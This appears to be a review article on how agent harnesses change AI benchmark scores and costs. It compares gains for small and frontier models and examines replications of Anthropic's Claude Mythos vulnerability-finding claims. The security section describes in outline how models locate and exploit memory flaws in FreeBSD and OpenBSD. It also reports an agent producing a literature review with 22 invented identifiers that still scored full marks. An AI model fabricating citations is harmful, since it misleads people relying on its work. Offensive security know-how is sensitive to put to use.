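In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found no clear advantage to running a model in the harness its developer designed around it. The test used 80 private programming tasks, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one called deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

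The average for Opus combines opposite results on two kinds of work. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from real codebases but 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

Models don't always score higher in their own developer's harness. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' harnesses with Inspect, a general-purpose evaluation harness, on 570 cases. The DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's harness, the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in its own, and the Claude, GPT and Qwen models showed no clear difference. In ShellBench, Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher in Hermes (65.3%) than in Anthropic's Claude Code (63.0%).

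But a model can do worse in a rival's harness. In Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7 and 8 points below their averages across harnesses, and OpenAI's models made more than twice as many tool calls as their average. A test that ran every model in Claude Code would have made Fable look clearly better than Astra and Sol, even though the three are nearly tied overall.

### Should benchmarks have to disclose the harness?

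Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody should use scores on long tasks to compare models unless the harness is public. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models in their example score within 4.9 points of each other in one standardised harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gains about twice that by moving from that harness to Claude Code. On a leaderboard that lists only models' names, this gain would look like an improvement in the model. Customers might then pay for a better model when they needed a better harness, and researchers might misdirect their efforts.

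They propose that each benchmark entry include a "Harness Card" listing the tools, the step and time limits, the rules for trimming context and retrying, the checks, the permissions and the logs. They also ask researchers to test at least two models in two harnesses, with everything else held constant, when crediting a gain to the model or the harness.

One could instead require every model to use the same harness, which is simpler but can understate some models' abilities. In the examples above, the DeepSeek model would lose 4.4 points if a benchmark allowed only Inspect, and OpenAI's models could lose far more in Terminus-2 under a tight time limit. The rule would also hide real improvements a developer made to its own harness.

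Disclosure is also limited because a card can show that two harnesses differed, but not what either model would have scored with the other harness. The card also needs an exact version number, since popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to research cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. That paper recommends publishing a repeat run beside every claimed harness gain.

### How the harness changes the cost

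A harness sends the whole context again with every call, but providers store text they have already processed in a cache and charge much less to read it again. Park and colleagues write the cost of one call as

cost = p<sub>r</sub>R + p<sub>w</sub>W + p<sub>u</sub>U + p<sub>o</sub>O

where R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the new tokens written to it, U the new tokens left out of it and O the tokens the model produces. Each p is the price per token of that kind.

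At the prices paid for Claude Opus 5.5, reading 100,000 cached tokens costs 2.2 cents, while writing a 100-token command costs only 0.22 cents. Every step adds another charge for reading the context, so a harness can raise the cost by using long instructions, keeping old material or taking more steps. In the longest sessions, these repeated reads made up as much as 73% of the bill.

Claude Code starts with about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while Park and colleagues' simplest harness starts with 240. For the same model and tasks, the choice of harness changed the cost by up to a factor of 2.6. However, a harness with a short prompt can still be expensive to run. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Because of the longer history, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, even though its instructions are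 much shorter.

The difference depends on the model. In that study, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

Vats and Golev report a much larger gap. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the harness Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The true ratio is probably well below 40, because Goose's total is suspiciously low. It averages about 750 tokens per turn, less than many harnesses use for their tool descriptions alone. Vats and Golev used each harness's own count, and they acknowledge that differences in counting may explain part of the gap.

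Cost comparisons can easily go wrong because some harnesses include cached tokens in their input count and others list them separately. The first version of Arjmandi's study counted tokens the same way for every harness, which overstated some of the neutral harness's costs by five to eight times. In the corrected figures for Opus 4.8, the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own harness, though this is still uncertain because some usage records are missing.

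A cheaper model can also lose most of its price advantage if it uses more tokens in a harness. *ARCHER* (2026) describes a harness for checking compliance with regulations. GPT-5.4 Mini costs 6.7 times less per input token than GPT-5.5, but in this harness it used 5.4 times as many input tokens and 7.8 times as many output tokens. It cost $4.00 per scenario, compared with $4.59 for GPT-5.5, and was 6.2 points less accurate.

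### Cost per solved task

What a buyer needs to know is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of tasks solved. The total includes failed attempts, automatic checks and the time people spend reviewing the results:

cost per solved task = (run + checks + review) ÷ pass rate

Each amount in the brackets is an average per attempt.

Every agent looks cheaper when the cost of its failures is left out. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, gives the cost of solving a task with GLM-5.3-Flash as $0.35 in Codex and $0.70 in Claude Code. But imec divided the cost of renting the chips by all 64 tasks attempted, including those the agents failed. Codex solved 33 tasks for $22.80, or $0.69 each, and Claude Code solved 32 for $45, or $1.41 each. imec also left out runs in which a third harness, Pi, got stuck until a four-hour limit stopped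 it, and a buyer would have to pay for those too.

Human review can reverse a ranking based on running costs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code at an average of 1.95 yuan each, and 36 of 90 in OpenCode at 0.54 yuan each. Including the failures, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Now suppose that the tests run for free and a person spends 20 yuan's worth of time reviewing each attempt:

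- **Claude Code:** (1.95 + 20) ÷ (41/90) = 48.2 yuan per solved task
- **OpenCode:** (0.54 + 20) ÷ (36/90) = 51.4 yuan per solved task

Claude Code becomes the cheaper choice once a review costs more than about 10 yuan (less than two dollars). This assumes its five-task lead is real, but 90 attempts are too few to be sure.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing a model. In ShellBench, an attempt cost $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra. Dividing by their pass rates gives $0.31 and $1.76 per solved task, so Sol is about 82% cheaper. If a person spends $5 of their time reviewing each attempt, the costs per solved task rise to $8.45 and $9.76, and Sol is only about 13% cheaper. GPT-6 Luna passed only 18.8% of attempts, so each solved task would cost $26.60 in review even if Luna were free to run.

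## Who gains more from a good harness, weak models or strong ones?

A better harness narrows the gap between a small model and a frontier model only if the small model gains more from it. Suppose the small model solves 40% of tasks in a plain harness and the frontier model solves 70%. If a better harness adds 10 points to each, the small model reaches 50% and the frontier model reaches 80%, so the gap is still 30 points.

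Because scores can't exceed 100%, a harness can narrow the gap between two models even when it prevents the same share of each model's failures. If a small model scores 40% and a frontier model 70%, preventing half of each model's failures raises them to 70% and 85%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, but the small model still fails twice as often. On an easy benchmark, the weaker model will usually appear to gain more.

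### Two opposite predictions

Weak models make more mistakes that a harness can fix. They repeat themselves, stop early and write tool calls in the wrong format, and ordinary code can catch much of this. A frontier model makes these mistakes less often, so the same code helps it less and may hinder it.

On the other hand, strong models make better use of a harness. A planning tool or a team of sub-agents is of little use to a model that plans badly. In Bellam's experiment, for example, larger models were far more likely to use the correct code they were given.

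The two arguments are about different kinds of harness. Restricting and correcting a model should help weak models most, while adding tools and freedom should help strong ones most, and real harnesses do some of both.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows theoretically that a harness running a search can solve problems that are beyond a model answering alone after a short chain of reasoning. An example is finding out whether a set of one-way roads leads from one city to another. Listing the roads out of one city is easy, and a harness can repeat that step, keeping track of the cities reached, until the search is over. The proof assumes NL ⊄ TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Roughly, it means that circuits of a fixed depth can't solve every search problem of this kind.

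They also trained "student" models to work without the harness that their "teachers" used. Students the same size as their teachers performed worse, but a larger student, a longer chain of reasoning or a simpler harness narrowed or closed the gap. This suggests that a large enough model needs the harness less, at least on tasks it can learn to do directly. It doesn't settle whether weak or strong models gain more from a harness with open-ended tools.

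### Measurements on larger models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the first prediction on assistant tasks. Before collecting any data, Starace registered the hypothesis that frontier models would depend less on the harness than mid-tier ones. Five models then answered 53 questions from GAIA's Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, three times each, in three harnesses. One is a plain loop of thinking and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that can send an answer back. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out. These are the percentages correct on Level 2:

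| Model | Plain loop | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, gained 28 points between its worst harness and its best, more than any other model. Haiku gained 19 from the same change, so the gap between them grew from 24 points to 33. Haiku's best score was lower than Opus's worst.

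The hypothesis failed at this level, but the strongest model gained most only among Anthropic's models, because GPT-5.5 varied by just 6 points. On the easier Level 1 questions, the hypothesis held for Anthropic's models, with ranges of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

Opus's 28-point range on Level 2 also depends on which runs are counted. The figures above leave out 314 runs that a fault in Anthropic's interface ended early. If those runs count as failures, Opus's range halves to 14 points and Haiku's becomes the largest of the five, at 20. Haiku still falls slightly further behind Opus, from 24 points to 27.

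Some of Opus's gain may come from better tools, because the plain loop had no text editor and had a web browser instead of the search tool in the other two harnesses. Those two harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. Between them, Opus's score changed by about one point, while Haiku lost half of its score when it had to follow its own plan without a rater. A weak model can be very sensitive to the harness just because a bad one lowers its score so much.

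Haiku didn't save money here either. Counting every run, Gemini with a written plan had the lowest cost per correct answer on Level 2, at $0.23, while every Haiku set-up cost at least $0.52.

In software work, the pattern depends on the task. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a shell, and OpenCode, a full product. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6.0 percentage points (18 repairs) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 repairs) with the strongest. With counts this small, part of the difference could be chance.

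Among the DeepSeek models, by contrast, OpenCode helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, only a little and the middle ones more. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest a threshold, where the weakest models can't exploit a complex harness and the strongest can manage without one.

On more open-ended work, the stronger models gained more. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch, with a working copy to experiment on. Only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. Results were similar on GitTaskBench, where agents work out how to use an existing codebase for a new job. Repairs, by contrast, follow a fairly fixed routine and change little code, and Hu and colleagues add that developers may have trained their newer models on repair tasks.

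A harness can correct even a strong model's bad habits if the task is hard enough. In one ProgramBench run, an agent in mini-SWE-agent tried out the data-processing program jq 133 times, and its own version of jq then passed 25% of the tests. In a harness with better tools and specialised sub-agents, it tried jq 43 times and passed 68%. With a calendar program, the agent made too few trials in mini-SWE-agent, only 3, and passed 62% of the tests. In the better harness, it made 45 and passed 75%. Over the whole benchmark, the better harness raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 50.3.

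In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that elaborate harnesses hold strong models back. They wrote 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do. MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in three harnesses, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Claude Code, 64.6% in Hermes and 68.3% in mini-SWE-agent, the plainest of the three. Opus therefore led MiniMax by 6 points in Claude Code and 11.5 in mini-SWE-agent.

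This is weak evidence about the effect of model strength, because Opus's scores differ by only five tasks across harnesses. Qwen-3.6-Plus, a weaker model, varied almost as much, by 5.1 points. One of the tasks also suggests the opposite. It asks the agent to review a manuscript whose invented results all end in the same digits, and only Opus in Claude Code noticed the pattern.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary's study of terminal tasks compares small and large models most directly, and it also found that the large model benefited more from the better harness. On TBLite, the open-weight GLM-5.2 led Tmax-9B by 18 points in mini-SWE-agent (75.8% to 57.7%) and by 37 in Terminus-2 (84.2% to 47.1%). With each model in its best harness, the gap was 26.5 points. Terminus-2 requires the model to type into a live terminal using a complicated format, which the researchers think small models struggle with.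 They also tried a harness optimised for small models, but it barely helped Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 43.1% in it and 43.0% in mini-SWE-agent.

Each study tested so few models that an apparent effect of model strength may just be a good or bad fit between particular models and harnesses. Two studies found differences in fit that don't follow the models' strength. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Kimi K3 did best in the openJiuwen harness on all three sets of tasks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over the next best harness. None of the other four models did best in the same harness on all three sets. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that Codex suited a Qwen model better than the other harnesses did, but suited a Kimi model less well.

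### Very small models on one graphics card

In November 2026, the developers of the Mingbird harness studied models that are far smaller. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, took four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, all of which fit on a consumer graphics card, and ran them in Mingbird and four other harnesses. The 18 tasks include cleaning up a dataset and writing a risk register. Each requires certain files, and a script scores only those files, from 0 to 1. A run that reaches its time limit scores zero. These are the average scores:

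| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

The smallest model in Mingbird scored slightly higher than a model six times its size in OpenCode. But two repeats of the smallest model's run averaged 0.503 and 0.431, either of which would put it behind the larger model. The larger model scored 0.893 in pi, a minimal harness with four tools, so the harness caused most of its poor performance in OpenCode.

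Three of the 360 runs failed for technical reasons. Of the other 357, 127 left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally. Anyone who took a normal exit for success would have missed these 85 failures, and 40 of them had no error message in the log either. Mingbird left none of the required files in 4 of its 70 runs, while mini-SWE-agent left none in 50 of 72, mostly because the models couldn't keep to its reply format.

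One run shows how a small model can work for a long time and produce nothing. The pi harness has no tool for listing a folder, so the 0.75-billion-parameter model tried to do it through the shell. The folder's path contained a space, the model left out the quotation marks, and the shell returned an error. The model tried 274 times, all but one of them with the same command. Each error made the prompt longer, until it filled the context window and the run stopped. In the Mingbird harness, the same model scored 0.786 on this task. Mingbird disabled the repeated call and cleared most of the history, and the model then wrote the file.

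Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around six checks on whether the work is finished, but these mattered less than they expected. Switching off all six lowered the average by 0.080 for the smallest model and 0.117 for the 1.9-billion-parameter model, and made almost no difference for the two larger ones. All four effects were small enough to be due to chance.

Mingbird's rule that blocks repeated tool calls had a much larger effect. When Wang and Huang removed only this rule, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411, and on eight of the 18 tasks it no longer produced any of the required files. The size of the effect is uncertain, because they ran each task only once per condition, and rerunning a task with nothing changed moves its score by 0.37 on average. But removing the rule never led the model to produce required files on a task where it had produced none before, and a split of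 eight to none is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

Whether the harness matters more or less as models grow depends on which harnesses are compared. On the tasks with usable results throughout, Mingbird's lead over the best other harness falls from 0.461 at the smallest size to 0.071 at the largest, mainly because pi improves so much with a better model. The gap between the best and worst harness rises from 0.653 to 0.782 on the same tasks, but mini-SWE-agent fails at nearly every size, so the gap grows whenever the other harnesses improve. Without mini-SWE-agent, the gap shows no clear trend.

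The comparison across model sizes has other problems. At 4.7 billion parameters, Mingbird and goose both get full marks on eight of the 18 tasks, which leaves little room for a difference between them. The models also don't differ only in size, since the 3.7-billion one is from IBM's Granite family and the others are Qwen3.5 models. Wang and Huang conclude that four sizes can't settle whether the gain from a better harness grows or shrinks as models get larger.

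They also wrote the winning harness, the tasks and the scoring script. They built Mingbird for Windows, where the tests ran, while the other harnesses passed the models' commands to a Unix shell. The scoring is shallow, and 44 of the 117 checks test only whether a file exists. One literature review got full marks although 22 of its 28 article identifiers were invented. When two people reviewed 34 runs with perfect scores, both judged the content wrong in eight. So the study is good evidence that a harness can keep a very small model working, but much weaker evidence that the model does the work well.

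### What a harness can't supply

Small and large models fail in much the same ways. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 classify failed attempts at terminal tasks, and the most common problems for every model included repeating steps, ignoring part of the instructions and checking the work poorly. The two 9-billion-parameter models did all three more often than GLM-5.2.

A harness can interrupt a model that is repeating itself and run a test if someone has written one. Without a test, the model has to judge its own work, and small models do this poorly even when they have good attempts to choose from. When Suvarna and colleagues had models choose among GLM-5.2's attempts on TBLite, GLM-5.2 got 74% of the way from a random choice to a perfect one, while the two small models got 31% and 32% of the way.

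Training for terminal tasks didn't make the model much better at choosing among attempts. Tmax-9B scored only one to three points higher than Qwen3.5-9B, the model it came from.

Small models are also worse at predicting whether they will succeed. Before starting a TBLite task, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances by 13 points on average, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. This may be one reason cheap models ask for advice too late.

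### How errors add up over a long task

Small differences in reliability become large over many steps. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task correctly in 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that gets 99.9% right does so in 90%.

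Now add a harness that checks each step perfectly and allows one retry. A step fails only if both tries fail, which for the first model happens once in 10,000 steps (0.01²). It now finishes in 99% of runs (0.9999¹⁰⁰). The table gives the chance of success without the check and then with it:

| Right per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% → 39% | 0% → 0% |
| 90% | 35% → 90% | 0% → 37% |
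| 99% | 90% → 99.9% | 37% → 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% → 100% | 90% → 99.99% |

If a weak model gets each step right 90% of the time and a strong one 99% of the time, the check cuts the gap between their success rates on the 10-step task from 56 points to 9. On the 100-step task, the same check widens the gap from 37 points to 62, because the strong model was close to finishing and the weak one was not. So the same harness can help either model more, depending on the length of the task.

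Perfect checks are rare. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, the 99% model finishes 100 steps in 60% of runs, and the 99.9% model in 95%. Retries help only if the model has a fair chance of getting the step right on the second try. A model that always gets the first 99 steps right and the last one wrong also has 99% accuracy per step, but it never finishes. The model that listed a folder 274 times was stuck like this until Mingbird stopped it.

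Real tasks are less strict than the formula because an agent can often notice and fix a mistake later, but they can also be harsher because one mistake may lead to others.

### Where the gains are largest

These results best fit the idea that a model needs some minimum ability before a harness helps, gains most on tasks just beyond its reach, and gains little on tasks that are already easy for it. That would explain why the middle DeepSeek models gained the most on repairs, and why Opus gained a lot on GAIA's harder level but almost nothing on the easier one. It also fits the Carnegie Mellon study, where tailored harnesses added 49 points for Gemma but only 15.5 for the weaker Ministral.

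An experiment with compression shows the pattern within a single model. Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes a model smaller but less capable. Wang and Huang ran the 3.7-billion-parameter Granite model at four levels of compression in the Mingbird and pi harnesses. At 3.15 bits per parameter, it scored close to zero in both. At 3.63 bits, it scored 0.458 in Mingbird and 0.195 in pi. At 4.85 and 6.50 bits, it scored above 0.85 in both, with a gap of at most 0.023 between the harnesses.

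These figures include credit for files that a run wrote before its time ran out. Under a strict time limit, Mingbird kept a lead of about 0.3 at the two highest levels because pi was slower. The peak in the middle therefore reflects the quality of the work, and someone with a fixed deadline would still benefit from the better harness at the highest levels.

On this reading, a better harness lets a small model catch up on tasks that are slightly too hard for it in a plain harness but already easy for the frontier model. Routine business tasks are often like this. On tasks at the edge of what the frontier model can do, a better harness is likely to widen the gap.

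Nobody has yet run a study designed to test this interpretation. Such a study would need harnesses that work at every model size, tasks the best models can't already complete, and at least two model families at each size.

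## Did cheap models reproduce the security findings of Claude Mythos?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that only selected organisations could use it. Within two days AISLE, a company that sells AI security software, reported that small open-weight models could do much of the same analysis at a tiny fraction of the price. Critics of Anthropic cited this as proof that Mythos's lead was mostly marketing. Other companies and researchers then ran their own tests. Their results ranged from complete success to complete failure, mainly because the testers gave the models different amounts of help and set them different goals.

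Security work of this kind has three main stages. Finding a flaw means pointing to the mistake in the code and explaining it. Confirming it means showing that it is real, ideally with an input that makes the program fail. Exploiting it means building a working attack, called an exploit. Most attempted replications covered only finding flaws, while Anthropic's strongest claims were about exploiting them.

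### What Anthropic reported

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws. They describe only a few, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. This left outsiders with a handful of cases to check, and most of them chose these two:

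- **FreeBSD.** A 17-year-old flaw in this free operating system, which is common on servers, gives an attacker full control of machines that run a certain file-sharing service. It is a well-known type of mistake, in which code copies data without checking that it fits.
- **OpenBSD.** A 27-year-old flaw in this security-focused operating system lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. It arises only when several conditions interact, and Carlini and colleagues call it "quite subtle".

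Anthropic's harness was simple. It ran Claude Code in a sealed environment containing the program and its source code, with a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. Mythos first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. The harness then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the most promising. Each agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions and wrote a report, and a final run of Mythos judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. Most of the flaws involved memory errors, which a standard tool detects when the program runs, so the agents had an almost perfect verifier.

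About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Anthropic also compared Mythos with its own earlier models. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs a website's code, into working exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos built 181 working exploits when Anthropic reran the experiment. Anthropic sells these models, so it benefits when people believe the newest one is far ahead.

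### AISLE's two tests

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE founder Stanislav Fort describes the company's first test. He gave eight models only the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, told them that it handles data from the network, and asked them to assess its security. Each model got a single prompt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 3.6 billion active parameters that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

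The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, even though the prompt pointed to the comparisons that go wrong. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3-32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

A reader named Chase Brower then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this check with six models, running each three times on both versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A program that called all code unsafe would also have found the flaw 18 times out of 18, so the detection rate alone doesn't show that a model can tell flawed code from safe code.

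A third exercise used a short program that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b judged it correctly, while every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 got it wrong. Fort concludes that security skill doesn't rise steadily with a model's size, and that the system around the model matters more than the model. The exercise used only one snippet, though, and GPT-OSS-120b failed it despite doing best on the other two. Fort acknowledges that none of these tests had a model find and exploit a flaw on its own.

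Fort's *System Over Model* describes the second test, for which AISLE built a scanner that goes through a codebase one file at a time. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws using that briefing and some worked examples, and reviews each finding over several rounds. It can search the rest of the code for text, but it can't run anything or choose where to look next. GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system) in ten hours. That scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the test runs cost less than $100 in total.

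Hundreds of findings survived the model's own review. Fort sorted them by confidence and went through the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real flaws that nobody had reported. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. So a very cheap model found new flaws in a heavily studied system, though the $100 doesn't include the time people spent reviewing the findings.

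AISLE tested the scanner on the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's report separately, by running it on the 1,653-line file that contains the flaw. Six models found it in 13 of 18 runs and raised only one false alarm in 18 runs on the repaired file. Three of these models had also taken the first test, which allows a direct comparison:

| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-32B | Found the flaw | False alarm on repaired code |
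|---|---|---|
| One function, single prompt | 9 of 9 runs | 4 of 9 runs |
| Whole file, scanner with review | 6 of 9 runs | 1 of 9 runs |

The review rounds probably account for much of the drop in false alarms, at the price of some missed detections.

Fort argues that running the scanner on any folder that contains the file would give the same result, because the scanner treats every file separately. That is true for detecting the flaw, but somebody would also have to pick it out from hundreds of other findings, and the test on a single file doesn't measure that. AISLE didn't report finding the OpenBSD flaw by scanning a folder and sorting through the findings. The scanner also missed most of 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

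### Larger pieces of code

Semgrep, which sells software that scans code for flaws, thought AISLE's prompts had revealed too much. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, eight times for each flaw. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.6-Plus. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer.

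Some cheap models came close to reproducing the findings. On FreeBSD, Opus named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming a different flaw. GPT-5.4 put the right function first and explained part of the mechanism in two runs. On OpenBSD, Opus never mentioned the right function, while Qwen mentioned it in every run but made it the main finding only once.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function. On FreeBSD, Opus and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all eight runs, and Qwen did so in six. On OpenBSD, most answers from Opus, GPT-5.4 and Qwen covered two of the flaw's three parts. DeepSeek described all three parts in one run but concluded that the code was safe.

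Semgrep's headline score of zero partly reflects strict grading, since full marks on FreeBSD required details beyond the right function and cause. Eight runs are also few for this kind of search. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts has an 85% chance of missing it in all eight runs. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Semgrep had no access to Mythos in April, so nobody knows how Mythos would have done under the same conditions.

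At University College London, David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled test on six of the flaws. Each model got the right file and tools for reading code, and made three attempts per flaw. People graded the answers. Only six of the 54 attempts found the target:

| Model | FreeBSD | One FFmpeg flaw | Other four flaws | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
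| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 12 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 | $3.50 |

There were four flaws that no model found when asked to look for them, including the one in OpenBSD. Most failures happened because a model settled early on other suspicious code in the same file. Kimi K2, the cheapest model, submitted the most candidates, but none was right.

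However, the test is weak evidence of what the cheap models of 2026 can do. It used the July 2025 version of Kimi K2. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but gives the identifier of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. The agents also had 15 minutes per stage and, unlike Mythos, couldn't run the programs.

The most successful replication was *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* by Vidoc Security, another company that sells a tool for finding security flaws. It used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode. Neither model is small, so the replication tested whether the strongest public models could reproduce Mythos's findings.

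Vidoc's harness has the model split a file into sections and then starts a separate agent on each section. Each agent can open other files to check its ideas. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs for each. Opus also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. For flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another encryption library, both models found something relevant but missed the actual mistake.

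Opus found the flaw in the OpenBSD file in zero of eight attempts with Semgrep's plain prompt and in three of three in Vidoc's harness. The most likely reason is that Vidoc's harness splits the file, which forces the model to look closely at every part. AISLE split the code by hand in its first test, knowing where the flaw was, while Vidoc had the model choose the sections itself. The model divided the FreeBSD file into 42 sections, and Vidoc doesn't say how many false alarms came from the agents on the 41 that didn't contain the flaw.

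The method is also expensive for large projects. Vidoc reports a cost of under $30 per file. Even at $3 per file, scanning all 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $105,000, so a user would first need to choose which files to scan, as Anthropic's harness does.

A harness made for security can be much cheaper. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes one that works out the rules a program is supposed to follow and looks for places where the code could break them. With the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, the harness took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had originally reported. This is promising for a cheap model, but the result covers only one known flaw.

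These are the results for the two most-tested flaws. Semgrep's row counts only fully correct answers:

| Test | What the models got | FreeBSD | OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | One function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Vidoc Security | File, split into sections | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| Fort, second test | File, in AISLE's scanner | 13 of 18 runs | not reported |
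| David and Gervais | File, short time limit | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| Semgrep | File, plain prompt | 0 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 runs |

The harness clearly matters. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in every run in both Vidoc's harness and AISLE's scanner, but with Semgrep's plain prompt it only partly identified the flaw, and in only two of eight runs. The difficulty of the flaw matters too. No cheap model in these tests fully explained the OpenBSD flaw unless the testers had already picked out the right function.

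### How many of the reported flaws are real?

A scanner's precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. A scanner that flags all code as unsafe has perfect recall but very low precision, and someone has to read all of its reports.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two even cheaper open-weight models, each of which fits on one consumer graphics card. The scanner checked about 50 files from the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw Mythos found. With Gemma-4-31b, it reported 30 flaws. clearbluejar read all 30 against the source code and judged that only one was a real defect, which is a precision of 3%. That defect wasn't the one Mythos found. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner reported 21 flaws and also missed the one Mythos found.

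The known flaw had been missed by chance. When clearbluejar reran Gemma on the right file, it detected the flaw in all 17 runs. GPT-OSS-20b had detected the flaw the first time, but its review rounds gave conflicting results and the scanner dropped it. When the review was repeated, the flaw survived 11 out of 14 times. The false alarms were a more persistent problem.

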